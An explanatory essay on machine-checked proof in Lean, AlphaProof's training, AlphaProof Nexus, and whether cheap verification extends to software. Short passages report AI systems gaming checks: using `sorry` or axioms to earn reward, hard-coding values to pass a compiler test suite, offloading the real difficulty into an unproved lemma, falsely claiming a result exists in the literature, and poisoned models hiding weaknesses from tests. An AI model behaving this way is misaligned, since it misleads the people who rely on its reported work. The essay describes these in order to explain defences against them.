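# Machine-checked proof as cheap verification, and whether it can extend to software, science and engineering

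## What a proof assistant checks, and what it leaves to people

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs. People write the statements and proofs in a formal language, which is strict enough for the program to test every step against fixed rules of logic. Lean, Rocq and Isabelle are well-known examples. Leonardo de Moura started Lean in 2013, and mathematicians have since used it to build Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proved theorems.

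AI developers took up Lean because a language model can write a long proof that reads well but has a gap an expert may need days to find. If the model writes the proof in Lean, a computer finds the gap. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, learned from the results of such checks. Very little other AI output can be checked so easily and reliably, and people would like the same kind of test for programs, devices and scientific claims. Whether that is possible depends a good deal on what the machine checks.

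### Statements as types

In ordinary programming, a type is the kind of thing an expression stands for. The expression 7 is a natural number, "hello" is a piece of text, and squaring is a function from natural numbers to natural numbers. If a programmer tries to square "hello", the type checker reports an error before the program runs.

Lean uses the same machinery for logic. Lean's official textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, treats a statement as a type and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. The statement "if p then q" is the type of functions that turn any proof of p into a proof of q, so proving an implication means writing such a function. Checking a proof then means checking whether an object has the type its author claims, which compilers do routinely.

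### The square of an even number is even

Here is a complete example.

```
def Even (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ r : Nat, n = r + r

theorem even_square (n : Nat) (h : Even n) : Even (n * n) :=
  match h with
  | ⟨k, hk⟩ => ⟨n * k, by rw [hk, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first line defines n as even if there is a number r with n = r + r. Mathlib uses the same definition in a more general setting. The next line, up to the sign `:=`, is the formal statement, the exact claim to be proved. Here the claim is that, given a natural number n and a proof h that n is even, n·n is even. Everything after the sign is the proof, which is a special case of the proof in the textbook *Mathematics in Lean* that any number times an even number is even.

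Since n is even, `h` contains a number k and a proof, `hk`, that n = k + k. To show that n·n is even, we need a number r with n·n = r + r. The proof uses r = n·k, which works because n·n = n·(k + k) = n·k + n·k by the distributive law. For example, if n is 6, then k is 3, r is 18, and 36 = 18 + 18.

The fragment that begins with `by` calls a tactic, a small program that writes part of a proof. This one replaces n by k + k, applies the distributive law, and outputs the full reasoning as a logical expression called the proof term. The proof term then goes to the kernel, the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects proofs.

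*Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing a kernel, describes the procedure. The kernel works out the type of the proof term piece by piece, with one rule for each form of expression, and compares the result with the statement. The outermost layer of our term is a function of n and h, so the kernel substitutes a placeholder for n and goes on to the body. It assumes only that the placeholder is a natural number, so the result will hold for every natural number. Where the term cites the distributive law, the kernel looks up the law's type by name, since it checked that theorem earlier. It then reaches the pair, which consists of n·k and a proof about it. By the definition of "there exists", the second half of the pair must be a proof of n·n = n·k + n·k. The kernel infers what the supplied piece proves and confirms that the two equations match. The type of the whole term is "for every natural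 number n, if n is even then n·n is even", which is the statement, so Lean records the theorem.

Now suppose the author had offered k·k in place of n·k. Normally the tactic would fail first and leave an unproved goal on the screen. If someone pasted in the old piece of proof to get past that stage, the kernel would check a proof of n·n = n·k + n·k where a proof of n·n = k·k + k·k is required. Because the types differ, the kernel would report an error and reject the theorem. In the lecture *Lean*, de Moura (2026) showed the same thing with a smaller example. With "odd" defined as 2k + 1, Lean accepts 1 as the value of k that makes 3 odd and rejects 2, because 2·2 + 1 is 5. A rejection means only that the proof failed, and the statement may still be true, as it is here.

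The kernel could miss a mistake in the first line of the example. Mathlib's file on even numbers defines a as even if a = r + r for some r, and as a square if a = r * r, so the two definitions differ by one character. Suppose the author typed the asterisk by accident while defining `Even`. The theorem would look the same and have an easier proof, using r = n. The kernel would correctly accept that proof, but the theorem would now be about perfect squares.

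A formal statement is faithful if it means what its author or user intended, and the kernel does not check this. Lean's reference manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. It describes a series of increasingly strict checks on the proof, all of which assume that the statement is right.

### Why a small kernel is enough

Tactics can be very complicated, and some surely have bugs. But every tactic has to produce a proof term for the kernel to check, so a faulty one may waste its user's time but cannot make a false theorem pass a correct kernel. Under this design, which computer scientists call the de Bruijn criterion, trust in a proof rests on the small program that checks it, however complicated the search that found it.

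The kernel also applies the same rules whoever or whatever wrote the term, whether a Fields medallist, a student or a language model. Because the kernel is small, other people can write their own and use it to recheck the proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes this as feasible for a dedicated amateur, though it would take more than an afternoon. *Verified Collaboration* (de Moura, 2025) mentions independent checkers written in C++, Rust and Lean. These are the main defence against a bug in the kernel, the only place where a bug could be serious.

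Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof and declare axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Both are useful in unfinished work, but either could make an empty proof look complete, so Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem rests on. For a genuine proof, the list contains at most three standard axioms. Lean's reference manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately malicious ones. When the stakes are high, it recommends that a person write the statement in a separate, trusted file, and that a tool named comparator then check that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement.

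### Why finding is slow and checking is fast

Gödel, Church and Turing showed in the 1930s that no mechanical procedure can settle every mathematical statement. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) points out that a program can still check a proof once somebody has found it. Finding a proof is a much larger task than checking one. If a proof has 20 steps, with 50 plausible moves at each step, there are about 10³⁴ possible sequences of moves, and a checker has to examine only one.

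The Liquid Tensor Experiment shows how much human work it can take to formalize a proof. In November 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked the Lean community to verify a theorem of his whose proof he did not entirely trust. Although the proof already existed on paper, the work took twenty months. By de Moura's dates, a team led by Johan Commelin had verified the crucial lemma in May 2021 and the whole theorem in July 2022. Once such a proof is in Lean, anyone can check it again by running a program. Terence Tao has described updating a Lean proof after a new paper improved a constant from 12 to 11. He and his collaborators changed the number in their main theorem, ran Lean again, and found that about 90% of several thousand lines still worked.

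Part of this speed comes from the logic and part from good engineering. A proof cites earlier theorems by name, and the kernel does not expand them. *Introduction to Lean*, a set of lecture notes, says this sharing makes a library of 283,000 theorems feasible. Lean can also check many proofs in parallel, because no proof depends on the inner details of another. But the kernel may have to unfold many definitions to test whether two expressions match, and a kernel that did this naively would probably be too slow for Mathlib. A well-built proof that took years to find can typically be checked in minutes, but not every proof is guaranteed to check that quickly.

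### Program verifiers that rely on a solver

Programmers who want proofs about code often use an automatic program verifier, such as Dafny or Verus, instead of a proof assistant. The programmer annotates the code, and the tool tries to find the proof. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) works through the same small program in Dafny, Verus (which handles Rust code) and Lean. The program searches a sorted list from the left and returns the position of the first entry that is at least as large as a target.

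The specification states formally what the program must do. The precondition, marked `requires`, is mainly that the list is sorted. The postcondition, marked `ensures`, is that every entry before the returned position is smaller than the target and every entry from there on is at least as large as the target. Because the loop may run any number of times, the programmer adds a loop invariant, a claim that stays true from one pass to the next. Here the invariant is mainly that every entry before the current position is smaller than the target.

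Dafny turns all this into logical conditions: the invariant holds at the start, each pass through the loop preserves it, and the postcondition follows when the loop ends. It sends them to an SMT solver such as Z3, an automatic prover for formulas about numbers, lists and similar objects. If the solver confirms them all, the program passes. The Lean version contains the same ideas, but the person writing it also has to write out why a later entry cannot be smaller than an earlier one, with separate cases for the current position and the positions after it.

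Dafny saves the programmer work, but its solver can't decide every condition. On some it may run forever or return "unknown", and the programmer doesn't learn whether the code is correct. Users also have to trust more software, because usually no small kernel checks the solver's answer. They rely on the solver, which is a large and intricate program, and on the translation from code to conditions. The introduction to Lean's textbook describes this as the general weakness of automated provers, which can have bugs and whose results are hard to confirm as correct. The two families overlap, however. De Moura, who worked on Z3 before Lean, has since written a Lean tactic with Kim Morrison called `grind`, which uses the solvers' methods but still produces proof terms for the kernel to check.

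### Translating a proof and translating a statement

Autoformalization is machine translation of informal mathematics or requirements into a formal language. People use the word for translating proofs and for translating statements, but the two carry very different risks.

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. This takes about one line of Lean, and a reader with school mathematics can see that the line matches the theorem. The informal proof is more than 200 pages long. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to formalize it, estimated that the Lean version would need over a million lines beyond what Mathlib already had. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean formalization of the theorem, according to the project history kept by the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean.

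If a machine mistranslates a lemma in a proof of that length, either the kernel will reject the lemma's proof, or the lemma will be true but useless and a later step will fail. Even a wrong definition does no harm to the final theorem if it occurs only inside the proof. Nobody has to read the million lines to know that the theorem holds. But if the machine mistranslates the statement of the theorem, the kernel gives no warning and certifies a different theorem from the one intended.

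With Fermat this danger is slight, because the statement uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. For other theorems it grows with the number of definitions the statement depends on. Buzzard, Commelin and Patrick Massot ran an entire project to define Scholze's perfectoid spaces in Lean, before anyone had proved much about them there. Anyone who wants to rely on a theorem about these spaces has to trust or read every layer of that definition.

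### Four quantities to keep apart

Specification cost is the work of writing a formal statement and making sure that it is faithful. Proof cost is the work of finding a proof of a given formal statement, and checking cost is the work of running the checker on the finished proof. The model gap is the difference between the mathematical model that a proof is about and the physical or social system that the model stands for. Further proving cannot make this gap smaller, so people have to measure and test the real system against the model, or accept the risk that the two differ.

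A theorem about even numbers has no model gap, because it is about the numbers themselves, but a gap already appears with software. De Moura reported in his 2026 lecture that a general-purpose AI had rewritten zlib, a C compression library, as a Lean program and had proved that decompressing the compressed data returns the original for any input under one gibibyte. The main equation of that specification fits on one line. The AI wrote the proof and a computer can check it, but the theorem is about the Lean program, not the C library. The Lean program also has to be compiled before it runs, and *Type Checking in Lean 4* lists Lean's compiler, a C compiler and the hardware as things that a user of the running program has to trust.

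de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, argued that the expense of writing proofs by hand was what had always held verification back, and that AI is now removing it. What remains, in his view, is writing specifications and models, and he regards that as useful work which developers ought to be doing anyway. He is Lean's chief architect and has every reason to be hopeful. Still, even he leaves it to people to read the formal specification and confirm that it is what they meant. AI is bringing proof cost down and checking cost was low already, so the dispute is about specification cost and the model gap: how large they are in a given field, and whether AI can reduce them too.

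## How AlphaProof learned from a proof checker

AlphaProof became good at finding Lean proofs mostly by trial and error. It attempted millions of problems, Lean checked the attempts, and the program trained on the ones that succeeded. DeepMind had used this kind of training, called reinforcement learning, for AlphaZero, which mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) explains how DeepMind adapted it to mathematics.

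AlphaZero could generate as many practice games as it needed because every game of Go starts from the same empty board. AlphaProof needed a supply of mathematical problems to practice on, and very few existed in Lean.

### One million problems become 80 million

The team got its problems by autoformalization. Lean experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand, from pre-algebra to Olympiad level, and wrote out their reasoning for about 50 of them. The team used this material to train a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro as a translator, then trained it further on problems that already had a correct Lean version. Two Lean statements can look different and mean the same thing, so a version of AlphaProof that used less compute tried to prove each new translation equivalent to the correct one. The team added the translations that passed to the translator's training data, which grew to about 70,000 examples.

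Over the project, the translator turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements. There were more statements than problems because the team asked for several translations of each problem and reran the collection through the translator whenever it improved. This took about 100,000 TPU-days. A TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, running for a day. AlphaProof's main training took about 80,000 TPU-days.

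Many of the translations were wrong. Shortly before the 2024 Olympiad, a panel of about three Lean experts checked the translator's versions of 50 past Olympiad problems and found 60% of them correct. The figure was 81.3% in algebra and 33.3% in combinatorics. Most of the million training problems were probably easier to translate, but the 80 million statements made from them must still have included millions of mistranslations.

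### Proving as a game

At each stage of a proof, Lean can display the available facts and the goals that remain. AlphaProof treats this display as a position in a game and a tactic as a move. If the tactic works, Lean returns a new position, and when no goals remain, the proof is complete.

The proof network, a language model with 3 billion parameters, proposes the moves. The team trained it first on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 examples from Mathlib. Each example pairs a position with the tactic a human author used there. Given a position, the network outputs promising tactics and an estimate of how many steps remain in the proof.

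In their supplement, Hubert and colleagues give AlphaProof's two-tactic proof of a problem from the 2020 Olympiad. The task is to show that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)·aᵃ·bᵇ·cᶜ·dᵈ is less than 1 when a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 and the four numbers add up to 1. The hard part is finding the two tactics among all the lines one could write. The first cites a Mathlib theorem about weighted averages, which implies that aᵃ·bᵇ·cᶜ·dᵈ is at most a² + b² + c² + d². The second calls `nlinarith`, which tries to derive an inequality by multiplying and adding known ones, and gives it the cubes of a − b, b − c, c − d and 1 − a as hints.

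For that AlphaProof uses a tree search. Starting from the statement, it follows a path of tactics to a position it has not explored yet, and there the network proposes six tactics. Lean runs them, and the search discards those that fail and merges those that lead to the same position. The network's estimate for the new position then updates the figures for every tactic along the path. To decide which path to follow next, the search picks the tactic with the highest score at each position:

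```
score = Q + c · P · √N / (n + 1)
```

Q is high if few steps seem to remain. It equals 0.99 to the power (steps left − 1), which is 1 when one step is left and about 0.5 when 70 are left. P reflects the network's preference for the tactic, N is the number of times the search has tried any tactic at this position, and n is the number of times it has tried this one. c sets how much exploration counts. Since n is in the denominator, trying one tactic repeatedly shifts the search toward tactics it has tried less.

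Some tactics split a goal into several subgoals, all of which must be proved. In these cases the search reverses its usual preference and favours the subgoal that looks hardest, because proving the easier ones is useless if the hardest can't be proved.

### What counts as success

Each tactic carries a reward of −1, so the two-line proof above scores −2 and a longer proof would score less. If a proof splits into branches, only the longest branch counts, which encourages AlphaProof to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty. The network trains only on proofs and disproofs that Lean has verified. The system discards failed attempts, even those that are nearly right.

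A scheduling program assigns each problem to be either proved or disproved, with equal probability. A first attempt gets 250 rounds of search, and the limit rises by 17% with each recent failure, up to 16,000. The scheduler gives more weight to problems that are new or that AlphaProof solves only some of the time. A problem's weight falls to a tenth if AlphaProof has failed at it many times, and to a thousandth if AlphaProof has mastered it. Once AlphaProof disproves a statement, the scheduler drops it.

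A program trained on a reward may learn to earn it without doing the intended task. In Lean, it could do so with `sorry`, which closes any goal without a proof, or with the private axioms that the AlphaProof team added to close goals temporarily during the search. AlphaProof therefore runs each finished proof through the ordinary version of Lean again and checks that it depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

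After this training, AlphaProof solved 33.2% of 258 non-geometry problems from past Olympiads when given two minutes on one TPU per problem, and 43.7% when given twelve hours. Experts had translated these test problems into Lean by hand, and the team had removed similar problems from the training data.

### Why a mistranslation does no harm in training

Hubert and colleagues state that each translated problem is useful for training "regardless of its fidelity to the original natural-language problem". For example, the mistyped definition of `Even` turned a theorem about even numbers into one about perfect squares, but AlphaProof is never given the English problem and can still learn from a correct proof about perfect squares. If the translator leaves out a condition and the statement becomes false, AlphaProof can learn from disproving it. In both cases Lean's result is correct for the statement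 as written, and the reward depends only on that result.

Bad translations, some of them trivial or pointless, still take up computing time before the scheduler moves on. If too many of the statements were odd, the network might also get good at the wrong sort of mathematics. The team made several translations of each problem partly to improve the odds that one of them was correct. Even with its largest compute budget, AlphaProof solved only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems, against 72.6% in algebra, and combinatorics was also where the translator did worst. Poor translations may have contributed to the low score, but combinatorics may also be harder for AlphaProof, and the results do not separate the two explanations.

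Flawed problem statements are acceptable as training material, but they are a problem when someone relies on the result. miniF2F, a public set of contest problems in Lean, contained some statements that were false and some whose assumptions contradicted each other. A prover can prove anything from contradictory assumptions, so it would score a point on those statements without solving the intended problem. The team had to correct the set before using it to measure AlphaProof.

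The argument also holds only if the statement is fixed before the prover starts. If a model wrote its own formal statement from an English request and was then rewarded for proving it, Lean would accept every proof, but the training would favour weak statements because they are easier to prove.

### Human ratings and unit tests

Chatbot developers often have people compare two answers, then train the model to make the preferred kind more likely. This works badly for proofs, because a rater may well prefer a fluent argument with a gap to a clumsy but correct one, and the model then learns to be fluent. Human rating is also too slow for any group of mathematicians to have judged several attempts at each of 80 million problems.

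Unit tests are a faster check. Each one runs code on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one, and a computer can run thousands of them without help. But if the tests for a sorting function use only three lists, a program can pass by storing the three sorted lists, and training a model to pass the tests would reward that program as much as one that can sort any list. A proof that the function sorts would have to cover every list.

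Errors in the check also matter more for code. A unit test represents what the user wants, so a test with the wrong expected output trains a model to write wrong code. AlphaProof can practice on almost any statement, because its practice problems are only meant to make it better at proving, not to represent what someone wants.

Without a proof checker, developers can judge a model's informal proof by comparing its final answer with a known one or by having a second model grade the reasoning. Hubert and colleagues object that the graders are not fully reliable and that neither method suits a problem nobody has solved yet. Lean can check a proof of a new theorem as easily as a proof of an old one.

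### Practice on one hard problem

If an ordinary search fails to solve a problem, AlphaProof can train further on it. Gemini writes variants of the Lean statement, such as simpler cases, generalizations and possible lemmas, and another program systematically alters the assumptions. Promising variants are used to generate more, for up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. AlphaProof then trains as usual on these variants and the original problem together. Nobody has to check whether a variant is true or even interesting, for the reason just given.

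Hubert and colleagues call this computationally intensive method test-time reinforcement learning. It raised the score on past Olympiad problems from 43.7% to 53.9% with 50 TPU-days per problem, and to 58.3% with 500 TPU-days.

### The 2024 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems worth seven points each, and contestants work on them in two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2024 the DeepMind team stopped AlphaProof's main training and fixed its settings before the problems came out. The team left the geometry problem to a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, because Mathlib lacked many of the concepts used in Olympiad geometry.

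Lean experts translated the other five problems by hand. The agreed rules allowed this, since the judges had told the team that they mainly wanted to know whether the system could solve the formal problems. The experts failed to formalize Problem 5, in combinatorics, on the first day. As a side experiment, the team ran its automatic translator, which translated Problems 1, 2 and 6 correctly.

Four of the five problems required an answer as well as a proof, for example "find all functions such that...". Gemini proposed 500 possible answers to each, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each candidate. This removed 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2, but only 7% of those to Problem 6. AlphaProof then trained for two to three days on variants of each problem. It proved Problems 1 and 6, both in algebra, and Problem 2, in number theory, but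 did not solve the two combinatorics problems. Only five contestants had solved Problem 6.

AlphaGeometry 2 solved Problem 4 within 19 seconds of receiving its formal version, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, gave full marks to all four solutions. They earned 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won.

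### AlphaProof Nexus

The Olympiad result is now mostly of historical interest. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) places the turning point for AI in math in the summer of 2025. It also describes a later test, First Proof, with problems at roughly the level of someone who has finished graduate school. AI models solved more than half of them, with varying amounts of human help.

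DeepMind's own next system was AlphaProof Nexus. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of it on open problems. In the basic version, a general language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, receives a Lean file with `sorry` where the proof should be. It edits the file, Lean reports the errors, and the model tries again. In the full version, several copies of the model work from a shared pool of partial proofs, a cheaper model ranks these proofs, and AlphaProof can fill small gaps. Runs can last hours or days, according to Aarhus University, whose mathematician Gergely Bérczi was the first to use the system for research.

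The team ran the full version on all 353 of Paul Erdős's open problems that volunteers had translated into Lean by early February 2026. The system solved nine, or about 2.5%. Two of these were parts of a question that Erdős and András Sárközy had asked in 1970. The computing cost a few hundred dollars per solved problem, not counting the money spent on the 344 it didn't solve.

Afterwards the team tried simpler systems on the nine problems the full version had solved. The basic version solved them all. On two of the harder problems the full version was two to five times cheaper, and on most of the others it cost about twice as much. AlphaProof on its own solved none, although the team ran only its tree search, without training on variants. Because the comparison covered only problems the full version had already solved, it doesn't show how the basic version would have done on all 353. Still,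 on these nine, a general model with access to Lean matched a system that included a prover trained at enormous expense. The team also ran the basic version with two smaller Gemini models, which solved nothing, so the basic version needs a strong model as well as access to Lean.

Lean's feedback exposes gaps that a hurried reader might accept in an ordinary proof. In its failed attempts, the model often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem, even when told not to. Sometimes it left a lemma unproved on the ground that the result was already in the literature, but no such result existed. In both cases the `sorry` marking the unproved lemma remained, so the proof did not count.

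Faithful statements mattered again because people meant to use these results. In two Erdős problems the word "density" was ambiguous, and the system found proofs under a reading that the team later replaced. It then proved the corrected versions too. In a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green, it proved a statement about real-valued functions, but Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. Numerical experiments suggested a counterexample to the intended claim. People formalized the question of whether the counterexample worked, and the system proved that it did.

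For a second set of problems, Gemini selected and formalized conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a public catalogue, and the team gave 492 of them to the prover. Before attempting a conjecture, the system had to prove that the Lean definition gave the right first few terms of the sequence. That test catches many wrong definitions, but it can't show that the formalized conjecture means what its author intended. People reviewed the results and accepted 44 as correctly formalized and new. This order saves effort because a person needs to examine a translation only after the machine has proved something about it.

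### Reasoning first, formalizing later

Tsoukalas and colleagues point out that most AI research results in Lean began as proofs in ordinary mathematical language. Google DeepMind's Aletheia and models from OpenAI look for such proofs, and other systems, including Aristotle and Gauss, translate many of them into Lean. The translation systems can also handle human proofs. Gauss, for example, helped formalize Maryna Viazovska's proof about the densest packing of spheres in eight dimensions.

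A model that reasons in ordinary language can use any idea in the literature, whether or not Mathlib defines it. AlphaProof Nexus has had most of its successes in areas where Mathlib is well developed, such as combinatorics and number theory. But people may build on an informal proof before an attempt to formalize it exposes a gap. Formalizing later also means that someone has to compare the claim in the informal paper with the one in the Lean file.

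## The case that cheap checking will spread beyond mathematics

Lean can check proofs about programs as well as proofs about numbers. Formal verification means proving that a program meets its specification, and until recently it was practical for only a handful of projects. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor and co-founder of the start-up &Truth, expects AI to change that. In a New York Times article of November 2026 by Cade Metz, he pointed to the open conjectures that AI has proved and said, "We can apply the same formal methods to verifying software."

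Others have argued this at more length. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gave mainly economic reasons, and de Moura made the fullest case in his essay of February 2026. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*, a statement by a research company in Oregon, is about security. At Stanford, Brando Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, presented formal proof as a form of scalable oversight, meaning a way for people to supervise AI work that is too long or too hard for them to check directly. Put together, their argument has six premises:

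1. People verified little software mainly because proofs were too expensive, and AI is removing that expense.
2. When the code changes, AI can rebuild the proof.
3. The checker applies the same rules whether a person or an AI wrote the code.
4. A proof covers every possible input, while tests cover only some.
5. A specification is much shorter than the code it governs, so a person can check it.
6. Engineers already know what they want their programs to do, and simply could not afford to prove that the programs do it.

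If all six are true, verified software should become ordinary.

### Who sells verification

Several of the people who make this argument also have a commercial interest in it. &Truth raised $70 million in seed funding in October 2026 (Kim, 2026, *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*). Ilya Sergey (2026), one of its founders, says it aims to "specify and prove all the world's software correct and secure".

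Two of its rivals began with AI for mathematics. Axiom raised $200 million in March 2026 at a valuation of $1.6 billion, and its chief executive called code verification "probably the next frontier" in The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026). Harmonic, valued at $1.45 billion, has extended its Aristotle model to C programs and chip designs, as CNA's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* reports. Galois does verification work for clients including Amazon Web Services (AWS) and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

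*When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026) identifies De Moura as both a vice president at AWS and Lean's chief architect. The Lean FRO distributes Lean for free, so his stake is mostly in people adopting it. Kleppmann's and Miranda's essays advertise no product, though Miranda encourages readers to support the Lean FRO. Many of the people best placed to judge the argument would gain if customers believed it, though that doesn't make it wrong.

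### Proof cost (premises 1 and 2)

De Moura recalls in Peterman's interview *Creator of Lean* that verifying a program used to take about ten times as long as writing it. He gave the same ratio in *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, an interview in the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante, and said that verification was therefore worthwhile only in critical areas such as cryptography. The ratio is one expert's rule of thumb, but it fits Kleppmann's example of the seL4 operating-system kernel, whose proof took 20 person-years. Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs.

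For most systems, Kleppmann argues, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them. Developers also have a weak incentive to pay for proofs, because much of the harm from bugs falls on users. A company that cares only about money will therefore verify a program if

```
losses the company avoids > specification cost + proof cost + checking cost
```

Checking a proof already takes little effort, and optimists expect the effort of producing one to fall towards zero. How much that would help depends on how much of the work of verification is producing proofs. Suppose a program takes one month to write and ten months to verify. If nine of those ten months went into proofs, automating them would leave one month of verification, and verification would make sense for many more programs. If only five months went into proofs, verification would still take five times as long as writing the program.

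De Moura's ratio doesn't separate the effort of writing specifications from the effort of proof, but he told Peterman that the specification "is not the most painful part" and that the worst of the work was writing and maintaining proofs. Premise 1 is true only if proofs used to take nearly all of the effort and AI can write them for real software. Barrett infers from mathematics that AI can do this, but Metz reports that training AI to verify code is significantly harder because software is much messier than mathematics.

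Optimists can point to large savings of time. Sergey used Claude to help verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts. A borrow checker rejects unsafe references to data. The work took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI, according to slides from Lean (2026). That is roughly four to five times faster, if the estimate is right. Claude did much of the routine work, but new proof strategies still needed human insight. More recently, Google DeepMind proved security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol in four weeks. Its researchers say such work has historically taken expert teams years, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026).

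These cases involved experts, but optimists expect the need for them to shrink. Kleppmann wrote in December 2025 that a specialist still had to guide the process, but extrapolated to full automation within a few years. Galois' scientists are more careful than the company's first statement. Mike Dodds's *What Happens to Software When Proof is Cheap?* (2026) makes its whole argument conditional: if mathematical reasoning becomes cheap, people could remove entire classes of bugs. Galois' *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure* adds that models may be repeating memorized proofs, and calls for tests on problems they have never seen.

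Premise 2 matters because programmers change most programs constantly. In the past, every change could break some of the proofs, and someone had to repair them one by one, often after forgetting why they had worked. De Moura told Peterman that he wanted to change a feature of Lean that somebody else's proofs used. He didn't know what the proofs were about, but he asked an AI to rewrite them without the feature, and it did.

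In a larger example, Microsoft engineers are rewriting SymCrypt, the company's main cryptographic library, in Rust. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean, where the team proves properties of it. The Lean slides quote Son Ho, who works on the project: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." The engineers keep adding versions optimized for particular chips, and according to the slides, the proofs adapt to these rewrites.

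Cryptography suits this approach well because a faster version of an encryption routine has to compute the same thing as the slow one, so the specification stays the same while the code changes. But if a company adds a feature or changes a refund rule, someone also has to revise the specification and decide whether the new version is right. AI can make premise 2 true of the proofs without reducing the work of revising and judging the specification.

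### What a finished proof is worth (premises 3 and 4)

Kleppmann thinks writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof. In a short summary of his essay, *AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, he adds that people save little time if they have to review AI-written code carefully. With a proof, he says, they could use the code without reading it.

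De Moura extends this to deliberate sabotage. Someone who tampered with a model's training data might get it to write code with a hidden weakness designed to pass the usual tests. But if the specification rules out that weakness, the proof would fail whatever the model had learned to do. He also thinks customers should not get the AI and the checker from the same vendor, and wants the checker to be open source and not controlled by any single company.

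Premise 3 is true only if the checker is correct. Kleppmann writes that the checker is a small program that is "itself verified", which is too strong in Lean's case. De Moura told Peterman that nobody has verified the kernel that comes with Lean. Mario Carneiro is working on a verified kernel, Lean4Lean, but de Moura relies mainly on the independent kernels.

For premise 4, de Moura gives the example of a program fitted to its tests, a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic built with a team of AI agents in two weeks. It can compile large real programs, but he says it also contains values hard-coded to satisfy the test suite. Better tests would probably catch this, as he acknowledges, but a program can be fitted to any fixed set of tests.

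Galois argues for proof on security grounds. With help from Claude Mythos and other AI models, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months together. Attackers can use similar models and need only one bug, so defenders have to find them all. Galois therefore wants developers to prove that whole classes of bugs are absent, and describes such a proof as the last patch a system needs.

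A machine-checked proof rules out only the bugs that its specification forbids. De Moura imagines an AI that rewrites a library for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. The new code gives correct results and passes every test, but it takes slightly longer for some secret keys than for others, so an attacker who timed it could learn something about the key. The specification in his example requires that the running time not depend on the key, so trying to prove this would expose the flaw. If the specification required only correct results, the library would satisfy it on every input, and Lean would accept the proof.

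The proof also needs a mathematical model that includes running time, which an ordinary account of what a program computes leaves out. De Moura says that Lean needs specialized languages for reasoning about timing and memory. Premise 4 is therefore true of any valid proof, but a customer gets the security Galois describes only if someone anticipated the danger and included it in both the specification and the model.

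### Specification cost (premises 5 and 6)

Miranda argues for short specifications using the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, where a person has to check only the one-line statement. He thinks most of what people care about, including love, can be expressed mathematically. He admits that autoformalization is hard and that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof.

His example is a theorem, and premise 5 holds only if the same is true of programs. A short specification saves work only if it includes what the user cares about. The one-line theorem about zlib guarantees that decompression restores the original data, but not that the compressed data is smaller, which is the reason people compress it. Someone could add a size requirement, but they would have to define it carefully, since no lossless method can shrink every file.

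Kleppmann says that writing a specification is much easier and quicker than writing the proof by hand. De Moura says it is easier than writing an optimized program, though "not always easy". Both claims are relative, so they could be true even of a specification that takes an expert several weeks.

De Moura offers a shortcut, which is to use a slow program that is obviously right as the specification for a fast one. For example, the obvious way to compute x¹⁰⁰⁰ is to start with x and multiply by x 999 times. A program that squares repeatedly needs only 14 multiplications, but it is easier to get wrong. The user writes the slow version, and the AI writes the fast one and proves that the two agree for every base and exponent. This should work well for compression, encryption and sorting. It helps less when nobody has settled what the program should do.

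Premise 6 comes from de Moura's essay, where he writes that "good engineers know what they want to build". He was more guarded with Peterman, saying that developers often start without knowing the exact specification, although they usually have some properties vaguely in mind. Lean itself has no full specification. Users keep asking for different behaviour from its simplifier, which rewrites expressions into simpler forms, so de Moura isn't sure what a complete specification would contain.

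Engineers therefore need an easy way to turn a vague idea into an exact statement. De Moura thinks trying to prove the statement will help, because a wrong assumption may show up as a step that nobody can prove. This works when the assumption makes the statement false, but if an engineer has forgotten to include a requirement, the proof may still succeed.

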